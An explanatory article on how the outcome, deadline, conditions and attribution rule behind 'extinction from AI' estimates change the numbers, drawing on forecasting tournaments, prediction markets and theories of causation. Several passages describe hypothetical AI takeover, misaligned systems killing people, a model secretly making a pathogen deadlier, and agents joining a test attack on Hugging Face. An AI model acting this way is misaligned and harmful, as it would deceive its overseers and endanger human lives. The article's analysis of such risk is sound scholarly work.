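# How the definition of "extinction from AI" changes estimates of its probability

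## What an estimate of extinction from AI measures

An estimate of extinction from AI is the probability that someone assigns to artificial intelligence causing the death of all humans. Researchers, company executives and forecasters have offered such estimates for years, often called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". These estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put his at 99.99%, while the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong record on short-term questions) in a 2022 tournament gave 0.38% by 2100. Much of that gap is real disagreement about what AI will do, but some of it arises because people are answering different questions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

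The numbers became a subject of public argument in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes all three posts. Hubinger's figure is his own, not Anthropic's, and he added that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

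Journalists soon reported Hubinger's number alongside 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hinton and Amodei have each used their figures for several outcomes, so the three numbers are not estimates of the same thing. In 2024 Hinton said that he privately put the "existential threat" above 50%, but arrived at 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of everybody he knew. In a 2025 interview with CBS he gave the same 10 to 20% for AI systems taking over, as Nolan reported in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" for AI killing all humans, though he also said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

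Amodei's estimate has been reported as the chance of three different outcomes. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) presented his range of 10 to 25% as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Asked for his p(doom) on stage that September, he said there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records no definition of "badly" and no time frame. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a summary of his June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, gives the same 10 to 25% as the chance of "civilizational collapse", which hundreds of millions of people could survive. Comparing Amodei's 25% with Hubinger's 10% therefore doesn't show that Amodei is more worried about extinction.

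The word "doom" also covers different causes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* called it a catch-all for paths that range from bad actors weaponising AI to systems slipping beyond human control. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop them. The usual explanation for how control might fail is misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Hinton made the same distinction in an interview that Ma (2026) described in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He said that a ruler such as Vladimir Putin could give an AI a malicious goal, but that an AI with an innocent goal might also derive harmful subgoals by itself. His example was a system told to reduce carbon dioxide that decides to get rid of people.

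Other writers use "doom" more narrowly. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, explained p(doom) as the likelihood that AI gets out of human control and kills everyone, which excludes misuse. Two readers who agree on how likely every possible future is could still report different numbers if one uses Axios's definition and the other uses Shendruk's.

### The four components of an estimate

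The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed early in his work on forecasting that many expert predictions were too vague to hold the experts to account. To fix this, he tied each forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline, as Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)*. An estimate of extinction from AI also depends on what the forecaster assumes about the future and which extinctions the forecaster attributes to AI. It therefore has four components: an outcome, a deadline, any conditions, and an attribution rule.

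The outcome being estimated may be extinction, existential catastrophe or global catastrophe. Extinction is the death of all humans, although forecasting questions often substitute a fall in population below some small number. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which covers both extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. Such destruction can include an irrecoverable collapse or a dystopia with billions of inhabitants. Global catastrophe has no settled threshold. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, whereas the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people.

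Scholars don't always separate these categories either. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that unaligned AI has a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports this as a one in ten chance of extinction, after telling readers that he would use the two terms interchangeably. Extinction is only one way to destroy that potential, so Ord's probability for extinction alone must be the same or lower.

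Deadlines are just as easily changed or dropped when estimates are repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk restated his claim as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, perhaps by mixing it with Coxon's "end of the decade". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the risk for that period. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two other estimates without a deadline. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the probability of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more.

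An estimate can also stay the same while its deadline changes. Hinton told the BBC that he used to think such a disaster might be 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now ten or fewer, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026). A 10% chance within ten years is far more alarming than a 10% chance within fifty. The deadline can also make a large difference to the estimate itself. Harford reports that the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a 2026 project in which AI systems do the forecasting, gives the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

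Conditions are the things a forecaster assumes before giving the number. The commonest is that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can stand in for human workers at nearly everything. If extinction from AI can happen only after AGI arrives, then

P(extinction from AI) = P(AGI) × P(extinction from AI, given AGI).

Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050, and extinction a 10% chance by then if AGI arrives, should answer 5% when asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2050 and 10% when asked for the probability if AGI arrives, even though the underlying belief is the same. Warnings can also be conditional or unconditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently,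 and that if this happens "most people could die". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he also said, without attaching a condition, that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. He gave no probability in either statement, and the death of most people is not extinction, so neither statement provides an estimate of extinction.

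The attribution rule determines which extinctions count as caused by AI. Suppose a sect uses an AI model to design a virus that kills everyone, and the model does what its users ask. A forecaster who counts only AI systems acting against their operators' wishes would exclude this case, while one who counts every extinction that would not have happened without AI would include it. Their estimates can therefore differ even if they agree on how likely the sect is to succeed. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists a pathway that is even harder to classify, in which AI advances bioscience and other fields faster than people can understand or govern them. This could happen even if nobody intended harm and no AI escaped control.

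Forecasters rarely state this component. GDN Online reported that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out. His post also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that he had loss of control in mind, but he did not say whether his 10% includes the sect and its virus. Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* put the risk from misaligned, power-seeking systems at about 5% by 2070. A commenter on the report pointed out that a forecaster who defines "risk from misaligned AI" narrowly can move some dangers into "AI-related risk in general" and so lower the headline number without becoming any less worried. The commenter advised publishing the wider total as well.

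### How far the outcome alone moves the number

Isolating the attribution rule's effect on an estimate requires knowing how much the other components affect it. The best evidence on one of these, the outcome, comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various risks, worked through four stages, first forecasting individually and then refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, it used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will say.

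The organisers asked about AI at two levels of severity. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these medians:

| Forecasters | Outcome from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
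| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is four times their estimate that it causes extinction by then, and the superforecasters' is between five and six times theirs. One reason teams gave for thinking extinction much harder to cause was that millions of people live in remote places, where an AI would have little incentive to make the effort to kill them.

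No fixed ratio converts an estimate of catastrophe from AI into an estimate of extinction. Superforecasters thought a catastrophe by 2030 was 100 times as likely as extinction. For 2100, the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal scoring gave 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of about 20. The choice of outcome can also change which risk ranks higher. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons (0.38% against 0.074%).

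The XPT also offers some evidence on how conditions affect estimates. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. However, the survey asked about human extinction without mentioning AI as the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100, with no condition. The superforecasters' increase may therefore come partly from assuming AGI and partly from dropping the requirement that AI be the cause, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

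The XPT's participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI systems can now work for long stretches on their own, find and exploit serious software flaws, and speed up AI research. According to SMARTmania, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Forecasters answering the XPT's questions today would have very different evidence, so the XPT's absolute probabilities are a poor guide to what informed people currently believe. The gap between its estimates for catastrophe and extinction is probably less out of date, since much of it depends on how hard it is to kill the last survivors, but more capable AI could narrow that gap too.

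### Catastrophes that the definition leaves out

The institute followed the tournament with an experiment on why people disagree, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. In this adversarial collaboration, the two groups worked together to find what divided them. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The groups barely converged, as the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

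"Existential catastrophe" here covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". The organisers defined unrecoverable collapse as a world economy below 1 trillion dollars a year (in 2022 dollars) or a population below 1 million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last without a break for at least a million years.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe from AI that he expects. In his view, AI systems that seize power would probably keep some humans alive and oversee a booming economy. They might kill billions of people while taking over and control nearly everything afterwards, but this would still not meet the definition. Nor would a takeover in which AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything. The institute's researchers replied that they had wanted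 a definition closer to Ord's but could not find satisfactory criteria for judging when an "unrecoverable dystopia" had begun. Their concerned advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would capture enough of the risk.

For Greenblatt, the choice of definition changes the estimate by a factor of four. The concerned participants do not seem to have shared his ratio, which would raise their 20% to 80%. As a check, the organisers also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned participants' median was 32%, about one and a half times their figure for existential catastrophe. The skeptics gave 1%, about eight times their own figure for existential catastrophe.

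Making the estimates conditional on AGI would have done almost nothing to bring the two groups' answers closer. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the skeptics putting the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. If an existential catastrophe from AI requires such systems, assuming they arrive raises the skeptics' estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%.

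The concerned group and the skeptics gave much closer estimates for a broader outcome with a much later deadline. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%, whereas their estimates for the narrower outcome and earlier deadline had differed by a factor of more than 100. Since the organisers changed the outcome and the deadline together, the result does not show how much each contributed. The later deadline must account for a good part of the convergence, however, because the concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs fairly evenly over the millennium. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the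 concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

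## Tests for whether AI caused an extinction

Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about what counts as a cause, but people who write forecasting questions about AI usually define it in a sentence or two, and sometimes not at all. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a question on a site where people bet mostly play money on future events, gives no rule for deciding whether AI caused the deaths. One commenter thought such a death toll most likely "if somebody uses non-superintelligent AI to build a pandemic", and asked whether that would count. The seven people who had traded on the question put the chance at 5% despite this ambiguity.

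### Five rules in use

An August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers used a very broad avoidability test, which attributed an existential catastrophe to AI if people could have avoided it by handling the "development, deployment or governance of AI" differently. The test covers catastrophes that AI causes directly. It also covers those for which AI is only a risk factor, meaning that it makes a catastrophe more likely without being the catastrophe itself, as long as the catastrophe would not have happened without AI. The test has no time limit and does not depend on anyone's intentions.

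The organisers of the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, required a closer link between AI and the deaths. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study that put the same question to 24 experts and superforecasters, restates their rule. An extinction is due to AI if AI was "the direct or proximate cause of the deaths", which includes events that "would not have occurred or would have counterfactually been extremely unlikely to occur" without AI. AI's involvement must also have been "substantial" and "within one year prior to the event". A later question on the forecasting site Metaculus, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024), uses the same rule. The 76 people who have answered it give it a 2% chance.

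An older question on the same site has a different test, which requires AI to be the principal cause. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks forecasters to suppose that a global catastrophe has killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and to estimate the chance that an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" was responsible. The criteria define this as a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)".

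Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate is for "unaligned" AI, a term that describes what the system was trying to do. Ord has a separate category for engineered pandemics.

Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* has the narrowest attribution rule. Its threshold is far short of extinction, but the same rule could be applied to extinction. The AI's actions must be "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators", and an incident does not count if the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. The rule also excludes "deaths resulting from human decisions" in which AI is merely a tool or assistant, such as in war. It is more generous in combining deaths from separate incidents involving different AI systems if they fall within 365 days.

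These rules are only roughly ordered from broad to narrow. The Ragnarök question has no time limit, so a slow catastrophe could qualify there and fail under the XPT's rule. Ord's category includes cases where an unaligned system's operators saw the danger coming, but the Manifold market excludes those cases. An estimate made under one rule is therefore not necessarily an upper limit for an estimate made under a rule that looks narrower.

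### One pathogen under all five rules

Suppose a group uses an AI model to design a pathogen, stores the pathogen in a freezer, and releases it three years later, killing everyone. The group could not have designed it unaided. The model did what its users asked, and AI had no part in producing or releasing the pathogen.

| Rule | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidability (2020 survey) | Yes | A model that refused, or tighter limits on who could use it, would have stopped the group |
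| Direct or proximate cause (XPT) | No | AI's involvement ended three years before the release |
| Principal cause (Ragnarök) | Unclear | The judge could name the model, the group or biotechnology |
| Unaligned AI (Ord) | Probably not | The model pursued the goal that its users gave it |
| Rogue AI (Manifold) | No | People decided to kill and used AI as a tool |

Small changes to the story would reverse some of these verdicts. If the group released the pathogen after six months, the extinction would count under the XPT's rule, even though AI did the same work. If the model secretly made the pathogen deadlier than the group wanted, Ord's category would probably apply, and the Manifold rule might too. If the group could have designed the pathogen without AI, only a little more slowly, the case for attributing the extinction to AI under the avoidability test would be much weaker, because a refusal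 from the model would only have delayed the attack.

### Catastrophes that AI could have prevented

The avoidability test may be too broad, because it may cover almost any existential catastrophe. When the 2020 survey's results came out, a reader described a world in which nobody has built AGI by 2050 and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe. If an aligned AGI would have prevented the war, humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by developing AI differently, so under this test the catastrophe is "due to AI". One organiser replied that they had meant to include such cases but agreed that respondents might not have realised it, and one respondent remembered being unsure.

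The same reasoning applies to an asteroid that a more advanced AI could have deflected, or a natural pandemic for which it could have found a vaccine. A forecaster who thinks future AI will be very powerful would then have to attribute most extinctions to AI, even those in which no AI was present. Another reader objected that the survey had combined the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, which call for opposite responses.

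The difficulty comes from treating an omission as a cause, a problem the computer scientist Joseph Halpern discusses in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). If one doctor's failure to treat a patient can be a cause of what happens to him, it is hard to explain why the same failure by 99 other doctors is not. People usually avoid this problem by appealing to what is normal. They blame the patient's own doctor, and they say that lightning caused a forest fire, although the fire also needed oxygen. Halpern includes normality in a refined definition of causation, but this would be of limited help here, because there is no agreed normal level of AI development by which to judge its absence a failure.

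If the test counts only AI that people actually built and used, it excludes the nuclear war and asteroid cases. It is then close to the but-for test.

### When AI is one of two sufficient causes

Under the but-for test, something is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. According to Halpern, it may be the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are civil claims for harm. The test gives sensible answers when a single chain of events leads to the outcome, but bad ones when two or more causes are each enough to produce it, which is called overdetermination.

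An AI system beyond its developers' control might release a lethal virus on the same day that a sect, which has never used AI, releases a different one. Either virus alone would kill everyone, and both would do so at the same speed. Humanity would still die out if only one of them had released its virus, so by the but-for test, neither caused the extinction. Halpern's example is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough.

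The UK Supreme Court faced this problem in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), when it considered whether insurance policies covered businesses' losses from the COVID-19 pandemic. The court used an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, recounted in *The law of causation*, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen could have done it. Nobody's push was necessary, so under the but-for test none of the twenty caused the fall. The court concluded that an event can be a proximate cause of a loss without passing the but-for test, if it combines with many similar events to make the loss sufficiently inevitable. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Supreme Court's application of causation principles has wide implications* (2021), said this confirmed the position in insurance law, but courts would not necessarily reach the same conclusion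 in other areas of law.

The bus example also shows why it matters whether a question is about AI in general or a particular system. Suppose twenty AI systems from different companies together overwhelm humanity's defences, when thirteen would have been enough. No single system is a but-for cause, but AI as a whole is, since humanity would survive if none of the twenty existed. The XPT's rule refers to AI as a whole, so overdetermination is a problem for it only if the other sufficient cause does not depend on AI.

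The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a fix called the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes his requirement that a cause be "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions". To apply the test, one looks for a group of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, then checks whether they would still be enough without the suspected cause. In the two-virus case, the conditions might be that the AI released its virus, everyone caught it, and nobody had a treatment. Together these are enough for extinction, but without the AI's release they are not, so the AI is a cause. This group doesn't need to include anything the sect did. The sect is also a cause, because its virus belongs to a separate group of conditions that passes the same test.

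Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, reach the same verdict with equations. Let A be 1 if the AI releases its virus and 0 if it doesn't, let S do the same for the sect, and let E be 1 if humanity dies out. Since either virus is enough,

E = max(A, S).

In the example, A and S are both 1. Changing A to 0 leaves E at 1, so the AI fails the but-for test. The Halpern–Pearl definition allows some of the other facts to be changed first. If S is changed to 0, E is 1 when A is 1 and 0 when A is 0. Extinction then depends on the AI, which is enough to make the AI a cause in the original situation. The same steps with A and S exchanged show that the sect is also a cause.

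The definition has to limit which facts may change, or it would also count events as causes when they never had time to take effect. Suppose now that the AI's virus kills within a week and the sect's within a month, so the AI's virus kills everyone before the sect's kills anyone. The but-for test still doesn't count the AI as a cause, because humanity would have died within the month anyway. The NESS test has the opposite problem, because the sect's release of its virus and everyone's infection look like a sufficient set, which would make the sect a cause too.

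Halpern makes this objection with a story in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient for her death, since she dies either way, and that the NESS test lacks a definition of "sufficient".

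If the model records which virus did the killing, the Halpern–Pearl definition gives the expected answer, that the AI's release caused the extinction and the sect's did not. To test the sect's release, one can suppose that the AI held back. The sect's release must then lead to extinction even if other facts along the way are reset to what they actually were. One of those facts is that the sect's virus killed nobody. The sect's release fails the test because humanity survives if neither virus kills anyone.

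Long deadlines make this kind of case more relevant to forecasts. Suppose that AI kills everyone in 2050, and that a nuclear war would otherwise have done so in 2080. AI is then a but-for cause of the extinction in 2050, but not of humanity being extinct by 2100. The XPT's wording refers to "the event", which favours the first reading. Even on the second, the strict test would probably lower an estimate only slightly. The tournament's superforecasters gave extinction from all causes by 2100 a probability of 1%, so if the risks are independent, something else would have caused extinction by then in at most about one in a hundred of the cases where AI did. The correction could be larger if the risks share a cause, such as a world war fought with every available weapon.

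Neither repair addresses the opposite complaint, that the but-for test counts too many things as causes. Beckers shows that anything that passes the but-for test is also a cause under the NESS test and all the definitions descended from Halpern and Pearl's, so these alternatives only add causes that the but-for test misses.

The results of these tests also depend on how someone describes the situation. Halpern takes an example from Wright in which one factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first factory could only have discharged all 15 units or none, the second factory's 13 units are not a cause. If the first could have discharged 4 units, those 13 units are a cause, because 4 and 13 together exceed the threshold while 4 alone does not. Similarly, whether AI's smaller contribution to an attack counts as a cause may depend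 on what else the attackers could have done.

Halpern considers this an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model best describes the world. But writers of forecasting questions rarely supply a model, and there is no accepted theory of causation they can cite instead. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) reports that Pearl's work inspired dozens of definitions of causation, and that testing them on problem cases has not produced a consensus. The paper derives twelve more and recommends one.

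### Proximate causes and the one-year limit

Many things that nobody would want to blame for an extinction, such as the invention of the transistor, pass the but-for test. Legal scholars deal with this by separating factual causes from legal ones. *Revisiting Concurrent Causation and Principles in English Insurance Law* explains that academic writing on tort uses "proximate cause" to mean the legal cause. A factual cause is proximate when it is close enough to the harm, in time or in the chain of events, to be treated as responsible for it.

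The XPT organisers' rule combines both ideas. It begins with "direct or proximate cause", then explains the phrase mainly through the but-for test, with added requirements about substantial involvement and time. Forecasters who relied only on the opening words could reach a different answer from those who applied the full explanation. For example, one scenario in the 2020 survey is a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without developments in AI. The survey describes the proximate cause as deliberate human action, so AI is not the proximate cause of the deaths in that sense. They would still count as caused by AI under the XPT's explanation if AI was substantially involved in the final year. McCaslin and colleagues also give a shorter version in which AI must be "a proximate cause", which leaves more room for other causes than "the proximate cause" would.

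Other writers use a directness requirement to exclude more cases. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* requires that the incident would not have happened without AI and that it be "a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output". Helping a person develop a weapon does not qualify unless the AI also takes part in the decisions that lead to the disaster. Under this rule, the stored pathogen would not count even if the group released it the next day.

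The one-year limit gives forecasters something definite to check, but it excludes causes that work slowly, even a clear loss of control if the delay is long enough. Suppose a misaligned AI spreads an infection that stays dormant for two years, and its developers notice a problem and shut it down after a month. Everyone then dies from what the AI did, but the AI was not involved in the year before the deaths. It is also unclear when the year ends. If a virus takes eighteen months to reduce the population below 5,000, "the event" could be the release, the first deaths or the moment the population crosses the threshold.

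The limit matters much less when AI stays involved. If people gradually hand over their economies and armies to AI systems and die out decades later as a result, the extinction can count because the systems are still running in the last year. So the limit mainly excludes extinctions where AI made a single contribution that ended early, such as a design, a discovery or a piece of advice.

The same rule will cover more cases as AI spreads. Once most laboratories and armies depend on AI, almost any human attempt to kill everyone will involve AI in its final year. Many cases will then depend on whether that involvement was "substantial", and the rule gives no threshold for this.

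### Choosing a principal cause

A principal-cause test avoids some of these problems because it puts each extinction in one category. Under the but-for test, a war, an AI model and a virus can all be causes of one extinction, so the shares of risk that people attribute to them can add up to more than 100%. However, a principal-cause test requires somebody to rank the causes, and the word "principally" doesn't specify a method for doing so.

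For the stored pathogen, one judge might attribute the catastrophe to AI because the group could not have acted without the model's design, while another might attribute it to the group because the model alone would have harmed nobody. A third might class the event as a biological catastrophe, which the Ragnarök series covers in separate questions. The choice would greatly affect the forecasts. In September 2024, forecasters answering other questions in the series gave an AI catastrophe a 65% chance of reducing the population by at least 95%, and a biological catastrophe an 8% chance, according to the page of Tamay, who wrote the series. The title is also unclear, because "failure-mode" suggests an AI that malfunctions, while the criteria require only that the catastrophe result from AI's deployment.

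Some question writers specify who will decide what caused the disaster. Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster* asks for the "primary cause" and leaves the decision to a consensus of authoritative sources, including scientific literature and AI safety reports. If there is no clear consensus, the market has no winner. This could work if people survived the disaster, but after an extinction nobody would be left to form a consensus, so forecasters can only guess how a hypothetical judge would interpret "primary cause".

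The median Ragnarök forecast on Metaculus fell from 35% in September 2024, with 368 forecasters, to 25% by June 2026, with 468. It first rose to 36.9% with 380 forecasters, then dropped to 30% with 384 and 28% with 410. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 15% to 75% when there were 380 forecasters, and from 13% to 54% when there were 410.

The drop from 36.9% to 30% probably happened because some earlier forecasters revised their answers, or because their old answers lost influence, as Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. Only four forecasters had joined, so they are unlikely to explain it. The highest answers also seem to have fallen furthest, given how much the top of the range fell.

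The forecast is conditional on a catastrophe having happened, so it measures AI's share of the risk. A drop in it therefore doesn't show that forecasters have become less worried about AI. It would fall if they became more afraid of nuclear war or pandemics and their view of AI stayed the same. It could also fall if they came to expect people to use AI to carry out an attack, and decided that such an attack would not result "principally" from AI.

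Turning the share into a probability requires the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. In October 2024, Metaculus showed 37% for AI's share and 30% for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100:

0.37 × 0.30 ≈ 0.11.

That gives about an 11% chance of a catastrophe principally due to AI, where a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity. The figure is rough because different people answered the two questions.

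### Unaligned systems and unforeseen harm

Ord's category depends on a property of the AI system, but it still needs a causal test. Suppose an unaligned AI reports a missile attack that isn't happening, and generals who have ignored several warnings about the system launch their own missiles. The deaths would not have happened without the AI, but they also required the generals' decision to launch and their earlier negligence. The word "unaligned" doesn't settle whether the AI's role is enough to put the extinction in Ord's category. It also doesn't specify whose goals the system must fail to share. The model that designed the stored pathogen was aligned with the group that used it, but presumably not with the company that built the model.

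The Manifold market excludes harm that an AI system's operators could reasonably have predicted, and harm from risks they knew about and ignored. Some of the people who build advanced AI have publicly warned that it could kill everyone. If one of their companies ran the system that did so, a judge could rule that the operators had known of the risk, and the deaths would not count as the work of a rogue AI. The rule was probably meant to exclude ordinary recklessness with a known fault, but its wording does not distinguish a known fault from a general warning about the technology.

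The eight people who had traded on Manifold's question gave a high probability despite its narrow attribution rule. They put the chance of "Never" at 22%, which implies a 78% chance that a rogue AI causes a million deaths by 2100. A market this small is weak evidence about the risk, and a million deaths is far short of extinction.

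## When humans intend the harm: separating misuse from AI acting on its own

Toby Ord's category of unaligned AI and Manifold's rogue-AI market generally leave out an extinction that people cause on purpose with an obedient AI system. Applying either one therefore requires judging who intended the killing, which is difficult when people and AI systems share the work. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, propose a decision tree for deciding this. They define "omnicide" as an event that kills all or almost all humans, so their categories include some disasters with survivors. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates.

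### Sorting extinctions by intent

The first question in the tree is whether the deaths resulted from an intent to kill. If not, the omnicide is unintentional. If so, the next question is who had that intent: a state, another human institution such as a company, individuals, or an AI system.

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story for each category. In the unintentional one, robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. In the story about states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines, and small violations escalate into a world war. In the story about institutions, a robotics company fighting its own government releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine to bargain with. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse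 their attack in a simulated world. In the last story, two AI systems seize power, and the AI regime eventually uses the remaining humans as raw material.

Some scenarios fit more than one category, so Critch and Tsimerman put each into the first one it fits. The categories, in order, are unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, and AI. The order matters only among the last four, since they all involve an intent to kill and so can't overlap with the first. Suppose a government tells an AI to destroy an enemy's army, and the AI decides that it would be safer with no humans left and kills everyone. Both the government and the AI intended to kill, so the case goes to states. If AI came before states, it would go to AI.

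The effect on an estimate is easy to state. Let H mean that some human intended to kill, and A that some AI system did. In the published order, the probability of omnicide by AI is

P(A and not H),

whereas with AI first it is

P(A) = P(A and not H) + P(A and H).

The difference, P(A and H), is the probability of the mixed cases. The total for all five categories stays the same, so the order affects only people who report the AI category by itself. The order of the human categories matters less for estimates of extinction from AI. If a general turns a state's weapons on humanity for private reasons, reordering might move the case from states to individuals, but it would still count as human intent.

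Critch and Tsimerman also borrow the doctrine of transferred intent from homicide law. Under this doctrine, someone who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murder, because the intent carries over to the victim. They extend this to collateral deaths, so if people intend to kill only part of the population and almost everyone dies as a result, they class the omnicide as intentional. A government that wanted only to defeat its neighbour can therefore be responsible for an "intentional" omnicide.

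It isn't clear how far this doctrine extends. In the story about AI, people who accept the new regime fight a global war against people who reject it, and the regime exterminates the survivors much later. The soldiers intended to kill, so if the extermination counts as a result of their victory, the first-match rule would move the story into a human category, although Critch and Tsimerman present it as omnicide by AI. They presumably regard the extermination as a separate act with its own intent, but they don't specify how closely the deaths must follow from the original act.

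In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) had earlier classified AI harms to whole societies according to the role of the people who create the technology. They first consider whether any unified group is accountable for it. If none is, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility". If one is, they consider whether its members expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended harm. Harm that the creators intended is either criminal or state weaponisation. If the creators expected harm and went ahead for profit or influence, the category is "willful indifference". The 2025 tree has no equivalent of this last category, so a company that knew its product might kill everyone would be in the same unintentional category as one that had no idea.

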